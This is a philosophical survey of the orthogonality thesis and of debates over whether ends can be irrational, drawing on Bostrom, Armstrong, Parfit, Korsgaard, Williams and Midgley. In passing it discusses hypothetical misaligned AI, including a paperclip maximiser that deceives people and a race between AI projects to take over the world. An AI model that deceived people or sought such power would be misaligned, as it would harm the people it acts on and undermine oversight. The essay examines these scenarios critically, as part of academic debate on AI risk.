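The paperclip calculation takes the plans and probabilities as given. A real agent has to find them out in limited time, so it must decide what is worth investigating. That decision depends on what it wants. A paperclip agent, for example, would presumably study wire before music. This dependence is why *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden".

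*Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that an efficient agent needs some way of ranking experiments, and that distinguishing facts from values does not supply one. It replies that agents with very different goals have reason to do much the same research. The paperclip agent needs to know physics, and it needs to understand people if it is to bargain with them or deceive them. It does not have to be curious, as long as it can see that the knowledge will be useful later. This argument works well for knowledge with many uses, but less well for knowledge such as how to comfort a frightened child, which a paperclip agent might never have reason to learn. But an agent with such gaps can still be extremely capable, and the gaps do not show that knowledge would change its goals.

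An agent may also have to reinterpret its goal as it learns more. The commenter who raised circular preferences asks whether a paperclip maximiser might interpret its goal loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. The original goal may not determine whether a charged plate counts as a paperclip, because nobody had thought of the question. We therefore can't always say what it would mean for a cleverer agent to have "the same goal", though this doesn't push the agent towards caring about people.

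Keeping a system's abilities separate from its goals can make it less efficient. *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post about the engineering side of the thesis, describes a trade-off between generality and efficiency, with complete orthogonality at one extreme. A system that repeatedly meets the same kinds of problem can save effort by specialising in them. For example, a chess player who has practised for years sees strong moves at a glance, but much of that skill becomes useless if she is asked to lose as quickly as possible, even though she knows the rules as well as ever. If an AI's abilities are like hers, changing the goal of a finished system could make it much less capable.

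That would not stop someone from training another system for the other goal from the start. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that reinforcement learning already works like this. Developers train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what it does, and they can train systems to do very well on more or less any such rule. He leaves open whether a system could learn all of a superintelligence's abilities from just any reward function. Perhaps it could learn enough only from rich and varied goals. If so, high intelligence would limit final goals somewhat, and the argument from planning gives no reason to rule this out.

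### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

Bostrom says that his thesis can draw support from the Humean theory of motivation, on which belief alone never moves anyone to act. The theory would block an objection that Danaher reconstructs along these lines:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
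3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

If the Humean theory is right, moral beliefs will not motivate an agent that has no desire to do what is right, and the objection fails. But many philosophers reject the theory, so Bostrom describes three ways his thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

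He suggests that an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. For example, a man may sincerely believe that he should visit his father in hospital but still go to a football match instead. Danaher doubts that the desire could always override such motivation, since he thinks a moral belief would provide a decisive reason. But a decisive reason may still fail to motivate someone, as it does in the man's case.

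*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* contains a better objection. An agent vastly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann might work out that some things aren't worth doing, and our ability to imagine a brilliant agent that only wants paperclips does not rule this out. If the agent did work this out, its desire for paperclips might fade. Bostrom would then need some reason to think that the desire could survive, and the desire's present strength is not enough. Even if it did survive, the agent would not be quite the one we first imagined, because it would have a conscience that it overrides. Paperclips would not be its only concern, although it would behave as if they were.

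Bostrom next suggests that a highly intelligent agent might lack the motivating beliefs. Danaher objects that good planning requires accurate beliefs, which is true, but an agent can know that people consider something wrong without believing that it is wrong. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids and still eat them at home. The paperclip agent needs only this kind of knowledge to predict when people will resist it. A moral realist can reply that the agent would still be missing a truth. Bostrom allows for this, since fully understanding moral facts might require a further faculty that an excellent planner could lack.

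Dung makes a related point about philosophers who hold that nobody can judge an act right without being moved to do it. They can accept that a machine could say that killing is wrong and then kill without hesitation, as long as they deny that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This suggestion seems to me the most promising of the three, because it requires only that an agent can plan well without moral beliefs of its own.

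Finally, Bostrom suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. He says the thesis would hold if someone could build such a system to pursue any final goal. Danaher rightly objects that this merely restates the thesis. The suggestion is still a useful warning that arguments about beliefs and desires may not apply to every machine. It also raises the question of what it means for a system without desires to have a goal. Armstrong's rough test is whether the system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals.

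### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong tries to show that denying the thesis is much harder than it looks. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises reward. AIXI can work with any reward signal, so it could pursue any goal that someone could measure, but no real computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines a being with some goal and AIXI's impossible resources. Its task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue that goal as well as possible. If the being succeeded, the machine would be a possible real-world agent with that goal.

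Someone who denies Armstrong's thesis has to say that there is at least one goal, outside his exceptions, for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient agent with this goal could exist in the real world.
- A designer with unlimited intelligence and resources, who had the goal, could not build one.
- A human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to build one would also fail.
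- A rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could not pursue it efficiently.
- No course of training or evolution could produce an efficient agent that pursued it.

The strong motive might be a powerful being's threat to destroy everybody if they fail. Armstrong admits that the other claims all follow from the one about real-world agents, so they are not independent evidence against the denier. They do show how much the denial involves. The claim about a society pursuing the goal is especially hard to believe for paperclips, because people readily organise to make things for money.

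The denier could reply that such a society really wants the money, so paperclips are only its instrumental goal, while the thesis concerns final goals. Armstrong answers that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and he imagines a machine that contains both the gunman and the victim. A simple part checks whether the number of paperclips is rising and punishes the rest of the machine if it isn't. By Armstrong's test, the whole machine has the goal of making paperclips. Someone who thinks that having a final goal means valuing it for its own sake will say that this machine contains a frightened agent and a simple monitor, neither of which values paperclips in that way.

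His argument from Oracles is better. An Oracle is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to a machine with ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine asks what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that produces the most paperclips. Together they would act as a superintelligent paperclip-maker, so anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. This is hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of different actions, and it would be odd if nobody could use those predictions for a different purpose. The argument assumes that the Oracle will answer whoever asks, but an Oracle that cared about human welfare might refuse.

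Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis might fail for the superintelligences that people design. They might all end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence, or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have, which he calls incompleteness. He argues that convergence is very unlikely, partly because designers who expected it would do everything they could to prevent it. He concedes that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, which would be enough to refute the thesis.

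### Four claims with one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims that need different evidence:

- There is no contradiction in a highly intelligent agent having any given final goal.
- Such an agent could exist and hold its own in any environment, whatever rivals or pressures it faced.
- It is as easy to build a capable agent with one final goal as with another.
- Current methods of training are about as likely to produce one final goal as another, so a system's intelligence tells us almost nothing about what it wants.

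Bostrom mostly argues that there is no contradiction in combining more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. *Architectural Wisdom* likewise restates the thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals are logically independent. Armstrong's thought experiments go a little further because they concern agents that could exist in our universe.

The number of possible minds also gives the thesis some support. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and that many chances for at least one mind to want paperclips. But as *Orthogonality Thesis* acknowledges, the same argument would equally support the existence of minds that believe two and two make five. The sceptical commenter compares it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many numbers.

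The claim about every environment is much stronger, and taken literally it is false. If the rulers of some world could read minds and destroyed anything that wanted paperclips, no paperclip agent would last long there. A more realistic threat to such an agent is competition from other agents. In the comments on *Orthogonality Thesis*, its main author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources. He is 99% confident that it could. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks this is far too confident, even if the maximiser had to be only 50% as efficient.

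Christiano suggests that systems that simply want to spread their own influence might have a basic advantage. A large system might contain many internal processes, some of which tend to multiply for their own sake, and a system with any other goal would have to spend effort controlling them. He doesn't think a small handicap would matter much. If two projects were racing to take over the world, and luck typically changed a project's productivity by a factor of two, one that was 5% less productive on average would still win about 48% of the time. The handicap would matter more with many competitors or over a longer race.

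If the thesis does fail in this way, Christiano expects it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. Its failure could equally mean that nobody can build a kind machine that is fully competitive, or that very intelligent machines would turn out to be kind, as people who doubt the thesis often hope.

*Orthogonality Thesis* also contains a "strong form" that sounds like the claim about ease of construction but concerns the difficulty of the agent's own thinking. An agent that wants paperclips need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because its thinking is only as hard as the problem of making paperclips. The alien story supports this fairly well. Engineers face the further difficulty of giving the agent its goal, and they can count paperclips more easily than they can measure justice. Bostrom himself denies that all goals are equally easy to build in.

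None of these arguments gives us probabilities for the systems that companies train. The arguments concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that tells us little about which ones will be built. Armstrong says that real developers will probably try to give their systems goals from a narrow range, though they may fail, or succeed and find that the goals weren't what they wanted.

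### Whether its defenders slide between versions

Critics accuse defenders of the thesis of arguing for the claim about logical possibility and then relying on the claim about likelihood. The sceptical commenter on *Orthogonality Thesis* says that it can be "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it. The name makes the two claims easier to confuse, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Someone who hears that intelligence and goals are orthogonal may well conclude that AI companies are picking goals at random.

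Some of the wording in the literature makes it easy to confuse what is possible with what is likely. Everitt and colleagues first state the thesis as a claim about which goals are compatible with intelligence. They then conclude that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter, but compatibility implies only that such goals might not emerge. Armstrong, too, writes that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the goals an agent could have. He means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that all combinations are about equally likely.

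In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the thesis as one step in a longer argument about catastrophe. He says that a machine that cares only about calculating pi is no less possible than one that values human welfare, and is technically much easier to build. He takes this to suggest that, without special effort, the first superintelligence may have such a goal. Belrose criticizes the book in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), and thinks the natural reading of this part is that Bostrom infers probability from mere possibility.

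This is a little unfair to Bostrom, because he relies on the extra premise that simple goals are easier to build in, and he says only that the first superintelligence "may" have one. But his argument depends almost entirely on that premise, which does not follow from the orthogonality thesis. The premise also seems less obvious for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing than for systems whose goals a programmer writes by hand.

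Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the orthogonality thesis one of the "crucial underpinnings" of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case that AI will bring disaster. Their case would fail if every superintelligence had to be good, but the thesis alone is not enough to establish that disaster will follow.

*Orthogonality Thesis* gives two practical reasons to care about the thesis: it is possible to build a nice AI, and it is possible to fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. The second reason does not follow merely from the possibility of a paperclip maximiser somewhere among all possible minds, since every AI that people could actually build might still turn out to be nice. The entry therefore adds a separate claim, called implementation dependence, that some of the methods people could realistically use would produce an AI with good values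 and others would not. This claim is weaker than a prediction of disaster, but it would be enough to show that developers have to choose their methods carefully.

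## Whether an end can be irrational

Instrumentalists hold that people can be irrational in the means they choose but never in what they want for its own sake. This is easy to accept for ordinary preferences, such as tea over coffee. Critics have therefore invented people whose aims are so odd that it is hard to believe they are making no mistake.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about pain and pleasure much as everyone does, except that he never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When the day comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit called this attitude Future-Tuesday Indifference.

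Hume could call a passion unreasonable only if it involved a false belief, and this man has none. Parfit's argument that he is irrational all the same is short:

1. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
2. The only thing this man could offer as a reason is that the worse pain will fall on a Tuesday.
3. That is no reason to prefer it.
4. So his preference is irrational.

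Parfit allows that people can have good reasons to choose the worse pain, such as penance or a wish to toughen themselves. He does not object to odd tastes, such as a love of cold showers. He quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who would simply like there to be parsley on the moon, which Parfit thinks an excellent whim.

Instrumentalists reject the first step. They think a basic preference needs no reason, and they can criticise the man only if his attitude frustrates something else he wants, which it rarely does. From Wednesday to Monday he doesn't care about the coming Tuesday. On Tuesday he bitterly wishes he had chosen differently, but he still doesn't care about the Tuesday after, so even then he has no motive to change his attitude.

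In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the attitude to the common habit of caring more about pain that is close in time, and said that it was only more obviously arbitrary. He also imagined someone who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This person would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. The cutoff looks arbitrary because nothing about the pain changes after twelve months. The ordinary habit has no cutoff, but it still gives less weight to a pain merely because of its date, so if arbitrariness is the fault, many people share it to some degree.

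Parfit's argument relies on readers finding its first and third steps obvious. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, notes that Parfit gives pain an importance for reason that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and that he offers no argument for the difference. Parfit would think this difference is obviously right, but Adams says that is another appeal to intuition.

The intuition that some ends are irrational might rest on a preference for simple aims, like scientists' preference for simple theories over ones with arbitrary exceptions. By this standard, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would be irrational. But the paperclip agent, which has a single aim and no exceptions, would be more rational than most parents, whose aims are more complicated.

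Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" defends the opposite view, that a fully coherent person of this kind would be strange but not irrational. The philosopher Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that she first sets aside the version in which the man's preferences change at midnight. That man is almost like two people sharing a body, one of whom plots all week against the other. Our unease about him may be partly moral, because he makes Tuesday's sufferer go through something against that sufferer's will.

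Street prefers to imagine a man called Indy, whose preferences stay the same all week. Through some quirk of evolution, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. If he has surgery that day, he feels the knife but does not mind it. Once we picture him in detail, booking an operation for a Tuesday looks quite sensible.

Chappell objects that Indy's preference looks sensible only because Indy isn't really suffering. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped caring about pain. His preference therefore follows a change in how pain affects him, while the man we were meant to judge cares about the day itself.

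To separate the two, Chappell has Indy choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, either of which a machine will give him. If he picks Tuesday, the machine will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If Indy picks Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

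The objection does show that Indy makes Tuesday indifference look better than it is. But Street could accept that a coherent eccentric would pick the machine on Tuesday and still deny that he is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the constructivists, who hold that a standard binds agents only through its relation to their own will, and the eccentric violates no standard he is committed to. Chappell replies that he intuitively seems irrational, but Parfit's argument had already ended with that intuition.

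### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn used another odd character to ask whether wanting something gives a person any reason to get it. He imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on every radio he saw that was off, though he did not want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this state gave him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so had no downside.

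Quinn's example is aimed at people who define a desire by what it disposes someone to do and also think that desires are the source of reasons. Michael Smith uses this kind of definition in his argument for the Humean theory of motivation. The definition may be enough to explain why the man reaches for the dial, but Quinn asked whether he has any reason to. Philippa Foot later drew on Quinn in arguing that reasons depend on what is good for human beings.

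Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, replies that Humeans need not say that a bare disposition gives anyone a reason. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings and to get tongue-tied in front of celebrities, and nobody infers that they value doing these things. Hubin bases reasons on what a person values for its own sake, and valuing takes more than a tendency to act.

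It is harder to say what else would give the man a reason to turn on radios. Suppose he is also pleased whenever a radio comes on and regrets each one he had to leave off. Hubin suspects that Quinn would still see no reason for him to turn them on. Many people would now say he has one, if only to spare himself the regret. But most of us think regret is worth avoiding whatever its source, so the reason we see may come from his peace of mind and have little to do with radios.

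We could offer him a pill that removes the disposition. If he takes it gladly, turning on radios was a compulsion. If he refuses because more radios would then stay silent, he seems to value having them on. An instrumentalist will say that he now has a reason to turn them on, just as a stamp collector has a reason to look for a missing stamp. Quinn's supporters will say that he has only become more eccentric, and that stamp collecting at least offers beauty, history and the fun of the search.

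### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the requirement to take the means to one's ends cannot be the only requirement of practical reason. One of her examples is a woman who decides to overcome her fear of roller coasters by riding one. When the moment comes, she is terrified and walks away. Most people would say she failed to take the means to her end. But if her behaviour always reveals what she most wants, then at that moment she most wanted to stay on the ground, and she achieved that end.

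The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A rule can guide people only if they are able to fail to follow it.
2. If people's ends are simply whatever they actually pursue, they can't fail to pursue their ends.
3. So anyone who thinks that the rule about means guides people must distinguish a person's ends from what that person actually pursues. The ends might be what the person has reason to want, or what they "really" want.
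4. In either case, the rule has force only if the person ought to pursue those ends, even when tempted by something else.
5. That is a requirement about ends, and a rule about means does not contain it.
6. So the rule about means cannot be the only requirement of practical reason.

Hubin illustrates the first step with the king in *The Little Prince*. When asked to order a sunset, the king checks an almanac and promises one for about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody ever disobeys him, but he has no authority, because he is careful to command only what would happen anyway.

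Some economists and decision theorists face the same problem because they define preferences by choices. Hubin imagines a man at a spa who pays a dollar to enter the hot tub, another for the sauna, another for the pool, and a fourth to get back into the hot tub. He has had a pleasant evening, yet his choices follow the same pattern as those of the agent with circular preferences who kept paying to swap drinks. If preferences are just choices, nobody can call one of them irrational but not the other.

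In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard herself argues that the rule about means gets its authority from the agent's autonomy. In her view, people who will an end commit themselves to pursuing it later too, even when they are tempted to give up. Someone who always gave way to dread or boredom would never really will anything. Different desires would control them at different times, and there would be no agent who acted.

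### The Humean replies

Hubin thinks that a Humean can easily distinguish a person's ends from what they pursue. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she believes this will help, but only standing up to her mother would. An instrumentalist can tell her to stop trying to keep the peace without judging her end.

He adds that someone can have an instrumental reason to get rid of an end. If Amelia's hope is unattainable and takes up time she needs for everything else she cares about, she would do better to give it up. An instrumentalist can't say that the hope is irrational in itself, but Hubin says that anyone who insists they should be able to is merely rejecting their theory.

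Amelia lacks information, however, while the woman at the roller coaster knows exactly what she would have to do. To call her irrational, an instrumentalist must say that she ought to act on her resolution rather than her terror, and Korsgaard asks where that "ought" comes from. Hubin answers by comparing reasons to laws. According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a statute is valid if lawmakers passed it in the way the legal system's basic rule lays down. The basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, because it only sets the test, and people simply accept it. Similarly, an action is rationally advisable for someone if it promotes what they value, and what they value is neither advisable nor inadvisable in itself.

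This meets Korsgaard's challenge, but it gives up much of what people wanted "rational" to mean. Hubin accepts that calling an action advisable in his sense does not endorse it, and says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have on his theory. If an instrumentalist of this sort says that there is nothing wrong with the paperclip agent's reasoning, they mean that its actions promote what it values, which nobody denied. A critic who thinks that the agent has a reason to spare people is using "reason" in another sense, and defining the first sense carefully does not show that there are no reasons in the second.

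Finlay's reply in *Against All Reason?* is more radical. He grants that a binding rule about means would require further rules about ends. But he thinks there are no such rules, so he concludes that there is no binding rule about means either.

He argues that people must be able to break a genuine command of reason, and that it must be so plainly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He then looks for a version of the rule that meets both conditions. It can't require people to take the necessary means to whatever they want, because a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring should drop the idea if he discovers that he could get one only by stealing it. It also can't require people to stop wanting anything they won't pursue, because someone who believes that only mass slaughter could bring about world peace may still value peace.

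The best version Finlay can find concerns intentions. If someone intends an end and believes that a certain act is necessary for it, they should either intend the act or stop intending the end. This is certainly reasonable, but he argues that nobody can break it, because intending an end already includes intending to do whatever one thinks it requires. Suppose a smoker resolves never to smoke again and lights a cigarette an hour later. Finlay cannot imagine the smoker still intending never to smoke again while doing this. The smoker has dropped the resolution, perhaps while swearing that this cigarette will be the last, and now only wishes to be rid of the habit.

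Many smokers would say they broke a resolution they still held. Finlay grants that someone in a rage may overlook an intention they still have in some sense, though he compares this to a lapse of memory. A bigger gap is that his argument covers only necessary means. He concedes that it may be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one without good reason, and says only that he would try to extend his argument to this. Most planning is choosing among several means that would all work, so this is where people most often need instrumental rationality.

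Finlay explains the everyday "ought" as relative to some end. Someone watching a crime documentary might say that the murderer should have used a gun, without thinking that reason demanded it. They are briefly taking the murderer's point of view. On this account, the paperclip agent ought to build another factory relative to the end of making paperclips, ought not to relative to the end of human survival, and there is no further fact about what it ought to do.

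A philosopher can doubt the rule about means without siding with Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz holds that failing to take the necessary means is wrong only if one has compelling reason to pursue the end. On this view, a burglar with no compelling reason to burgle makes no mistake if he can't be bothered to fetch his crowbar. Raz agrees with Finlay that the rule has no authority of its own, but he explains what people ought to do by what is worth doing, whether or not they want to do it.

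Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, keeps the rule but questions Korsgaard's idea that choosing an end involves endorsing it. People can be clever in pursuing things they don't think they should pursue. A man might plan an affair in meticulous detail while believing it is wrong. If he intends to meet his lover on Friday and knows he would have to leave work early, but never forms the intention to leave early, he has still made a mistake. Wallace traces the mistake to inconsistent beliefs. The man's intention to meet her involves believing that it is possible, but he also believes that it is possible only if he intends to leave early, and that he has no such intention. If Wallace is right, a requirement to take the means can bind someone who doesn't think their end is worth pursuing, and the last steps of Korsgaard's argument fail.

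### Petrol mistaken for gin

Bernard Williams tried to explain how people can be wrong about what they have reason to do without giving reason the power to choose their ends. His essay "Internal and External Reasons" describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams denies that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though the man thinks he has and isn't being irrational if he tries.

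Williams's test for whether people have a reason to do something is whether sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already moves them. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin. His wish gives him no reason to drink the petrol, because he would not want to drink it if he knew what it was. Presumably he also wants to stay alive, so he has a reason to put the glass down before he has any inclination to.

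Hume would have said much the same about the false belief. Williams goes further in two ways. First, he counts loyalties, long-term projects and habits of admiring or blaming among the things that already move a person, along with ordinary desires. Second, he thinks deliberating involves more than finding means. People decide which of two aims matters more, or fit both in by doing one first. They work out what would make an entertaining evening, given that they want one. Imagination can also create or destroy a desire. Someone who has always wanted to live abroad may lose the wish after picturing a wet Sunday there with nobody to call.

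All of this has to start from something the person already cares about. Williams discusses a man who treats his wife badly and has no affection, shame or other motive from which he could reason his way to treating her better. Williams would call him cruel and selfish, but would not say that he has a reason to change. He thought that people who insist the man has such a reason are bluffing.

Philosophers often correct a person's desires before deciding what it would be rational for them to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Humean can set aside a desire because it rests on a factual mistake, as Williams does with the man who wants to drink petrol he thinks is gin, but not merely because its object is bad.

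Parfit and others disagree with Williams because they believe in external reasons, meaning reasons that do not depend on what already moves a person. They usually agree that people must be able to become motivated by reflecting on their reasons, but deny that this reflection has to begin from an existing motive. They point out that people change their beliefs when they see good evidence, without first wanting to believe what it supports. If people can respond directly to reasons for belief, perhaps they can do the same with reasons for action.

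A defender of Williams can answer that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, so evidence can show that a belief is mistaken but not that a desire is. But if a single state can have both directions of fit, as the father's alarm beside the busy road seemed to, the comparison with evidence looks fairly good.

Williams would ask whether the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would care if he vividly imagined next Tuesday's operation. If he would, he has a reason to choose Wednesday. If he could picture every minute of it and still not care, Williams would have to agree with Street that he has no such reason. The paperclip agent is a clearer case, because picturing what it does to people would not make it care.

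### Making a vague end specific

In all of these arguments, ends are fixed and fairly precise, but most of the ends people live by are vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of being successful in one's career and loyal to one's friends. People can't look for ways to be loyal until they have some idea of what loyalty involves. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson argued that people work this out by deliberating, and that such deliberation is a kind of practical reasoning that instrumentalists have missed.

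Suppose Ruth wants to look after her father. He is eighty-four, has fallen twice this year, and insists on walking alone to his allotment. At first she assumes that looking after him means keeping him from harm, and concludes that she should stop the walks. Then she imagines him sitting indoors all week, safe, and realizes she would think she had failed him. So she wanted more for him than safety.

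She next considers letting him do whatever he likes. But she took away his car keys last winter, when his sight got worse, and is still sure she was right. She compares the two cases. Her father understands that he might fall, but he never accepted that he couldn't see the road. She decides that looking after him means helping him live the life he chooses, and overruling him only where he can't grasp the danger. She then thinks about means, and buys him a stick and a mobile phone.

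An instrumentalist can say that Ruth has reasoned only about the parts of her end. On this view, she always wanted to look after her father and has discovered what that consists of, much as someone who wants a complete set of stamps looks up which stamps belong to it. Some philosophers call such parts "constitutive means" and so count this as means-end reasoning.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan thinks that this label hides a real difference. When someone intends to respect a housemate's privacy and so knocks before coming in, knocking is what respecting that privacy consists of on that occasion, not a means of producing respect. Sylvan also adapts an example of Richardson's in which a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish is a salad, and decides that it would be very nice. The diner now wants the salad for its own sake, and so has reasoned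 from a general aim to a more specific one without treating the specific one as a means.

The comparison with the stamps also fails because a catalogue settles which stamps belong to the set, while nothing in Ruth's original wish settled what looking after her father required. Her brother might start from the same wish, reason just as carefully, and give more weight to safety. If neither of them has made a mistake, they have reasoned their way to different ends, and it seems fair to call this reasoning about ends.

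It is still not obvious what makes Ruth's conclusion reasoned and not just a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that there are no straightforward criteria for success in this kind of deliberation. But there are some signs of failure. Ruth would have deliberated badly if her conclusion had implied that she should give back the car keys, or if she had settled on it because it saved her trouble. Richardson's answer is roughly that a good specification fits well with a person's other ends and considered judgements, and that achieving this fit can require changing both the specification and those ends and judgements.

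According to Sylvan, Kolnai thought, contrary to the usual view, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Working out that a stick would steady Ruth's father is discovering a fact about sticks, and a neighbour with no interest in him could do it just as well.

In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram describes other ways of reasoning about what to want. People may learn more about the things they want, find them incompatible, and have to revise their desires. They may also learn what is worth wanting by noticing what they enjoy. If a man who has always aimed at a senior post finds, after a year in it, that he is happy only on the days when he teaches, he has evidence against his aim. A strict instrumentalist would have to say that he wanted happiness all along and was wrong about how to get it, but many people in his position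 never thought of the post as a way to be happy.

A moderate Humean can accept most of this. Ruth already loved her father, and deliberation made that love more definite, but it would not have made her care about him if she had started with no concern for him. How far such reasoning can take people therefore depends on how rich and vague their initial ends are. Someone who already cares about justice, friendship or a good life has a great deal to work out. An agent that wants paperclips may have to decide whether a bent pin counts as one, but that decision will not lead it to want something quite different.

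### What an irrational end would mean for the orthogonality thesis

Even if Parfit is right that some ends are irrational in themselves, the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could still be an excellent planner, as Bostrom said in reply to Parfit. He could find the surgeon with the best record, book a Tuesday slot, and sign a form that stops him from backing out on the day. His indifference affects what he plans for but not how well he plans, so it does not refute the orthogonality thesis. To refute it, a critic would have to show that whatever makes an agent good at planning also makes it notice the faults in its ends and change them. If anything, Parfit's example counts against this, since the man understands every relevant fact yet remains indifferent.

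Korsgaard's argument is also compatible with the thesis. If she is right, reason requires the paperclip agent to take the means to its end only if something makes that end worth pursuing. But the agent would take them even without such a requirement, just as a chess program finds strong moves without being under any obligation to win. By Armstrong's rough test for having a goal, Quinn's man has the goal of turning on radios, since he ends up doing it wherever he starts. A goal in that sense may be a very good predictor of what an agent will do even if it gives the agent no reason to do it.

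Some common statements of the thesis need to change, however. Saying that a perfectly rational agent could want anything assumes instrumentalism, which is in dispute, and the thesis requires only that a highly intelligent agent could. Decision theorists call agents rational if their preferences are consistent and they maximise expected utility. The paperclip agent might well meet that standard, but this does not show that it meets every standard of reason. Instrumentalism does not follow from the thesis either, since the existence of a clever agent with a crazy aim would not prove that the aim was beyond criticism.

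If Williams is right, people can say that such an agent is dangerous and that they have every reason to stop it, but not that it has a reason to stop. If Parfit is right, the agent is ignoring reasons that apply to it, so people can also call it mistaken, though they would need the same safeguards in either case.

The work on vague ends has a more practical consequence. Suppose Ruth goes away for a month and leaves a machine to look after her father. It may correctly predict that he would fall less often if it kept the front door locked, but that does not settle whether locking the door counts as looking after him. The machine could try to predict what Ruth would say, though if she has not thought it through, there may be no answer to predict. Somebody still has to deliberate about this, as Ruth did about the allotment, and that takes more than skill at finding means.

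## Reasonableness as fit with a creature's nature

Ruth could work out what looking after her father required because she already loved him, and reasoning had not given her that love. Midgley agreed with Hume that people start from feelings they did not choose. In the preface to the 2001 edition of *Wickedness* (1984), she writes that our "inborn emotional constitution is our only source of ideas about what is good". But she thought that these feelings conflict, so a creature that reflects has to put them in some order. In her view, some orders suit the creature better than others, and it takes reason to tell which.

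### Midgley's argument from conflict

Midgley spread the argument over several books and essays. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A social animal has several strong motives, and they sometimes conflict.
2. Its constitution gives these motives only a rough order, which does not settle every conflict in advance.
3. An animal that remembers what it has done, and thinks about it, cannot simply let the strongest motive of the moment win.
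4. So it needs priorities that it can keep to over time.
5. Some priorities suit its lasting needs better than others.
6. Finding out which ones do is a job for reason.
7. So reason can judge what a creature aims at as well as how it pursues it.

Midgley argues in *Beast and Man* (1978) that animals have many motives. In extracts from the book on the web page *Mary Midgley quotations*, she says that animals usually want various particular things while surviving, rather than survival itself, and that these wants can always clash. Evolution apparently did not put one motive, such as the desire for future pleasure, in charge of the rest, though it might have. People instead developed intelligence, which in some ways made the clashes worse by showing them more things to want.

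Midgley (1973) draws on studies of wild animals to show that nature supplies a rough order. In *The Concept of Beastliness*, she objects that philosophers since Plato have pictured the animal side of people as a lawless beast. Zoologists who watched real wolves found that they pair for life, respect each other's territories and normally spare a rival that submits. She argues that if wolves live by some order, the animal in us probably has some order too, and thinking only has to complete it. She does not think this order is gentle. Before people had weapons, they found it hard to kill one another, so they had little need of the wolf's inhibition against killing, and by the time they invented weapons it was too late to acquire one. Living according to human nature therefore can't mean following every natural impulse.

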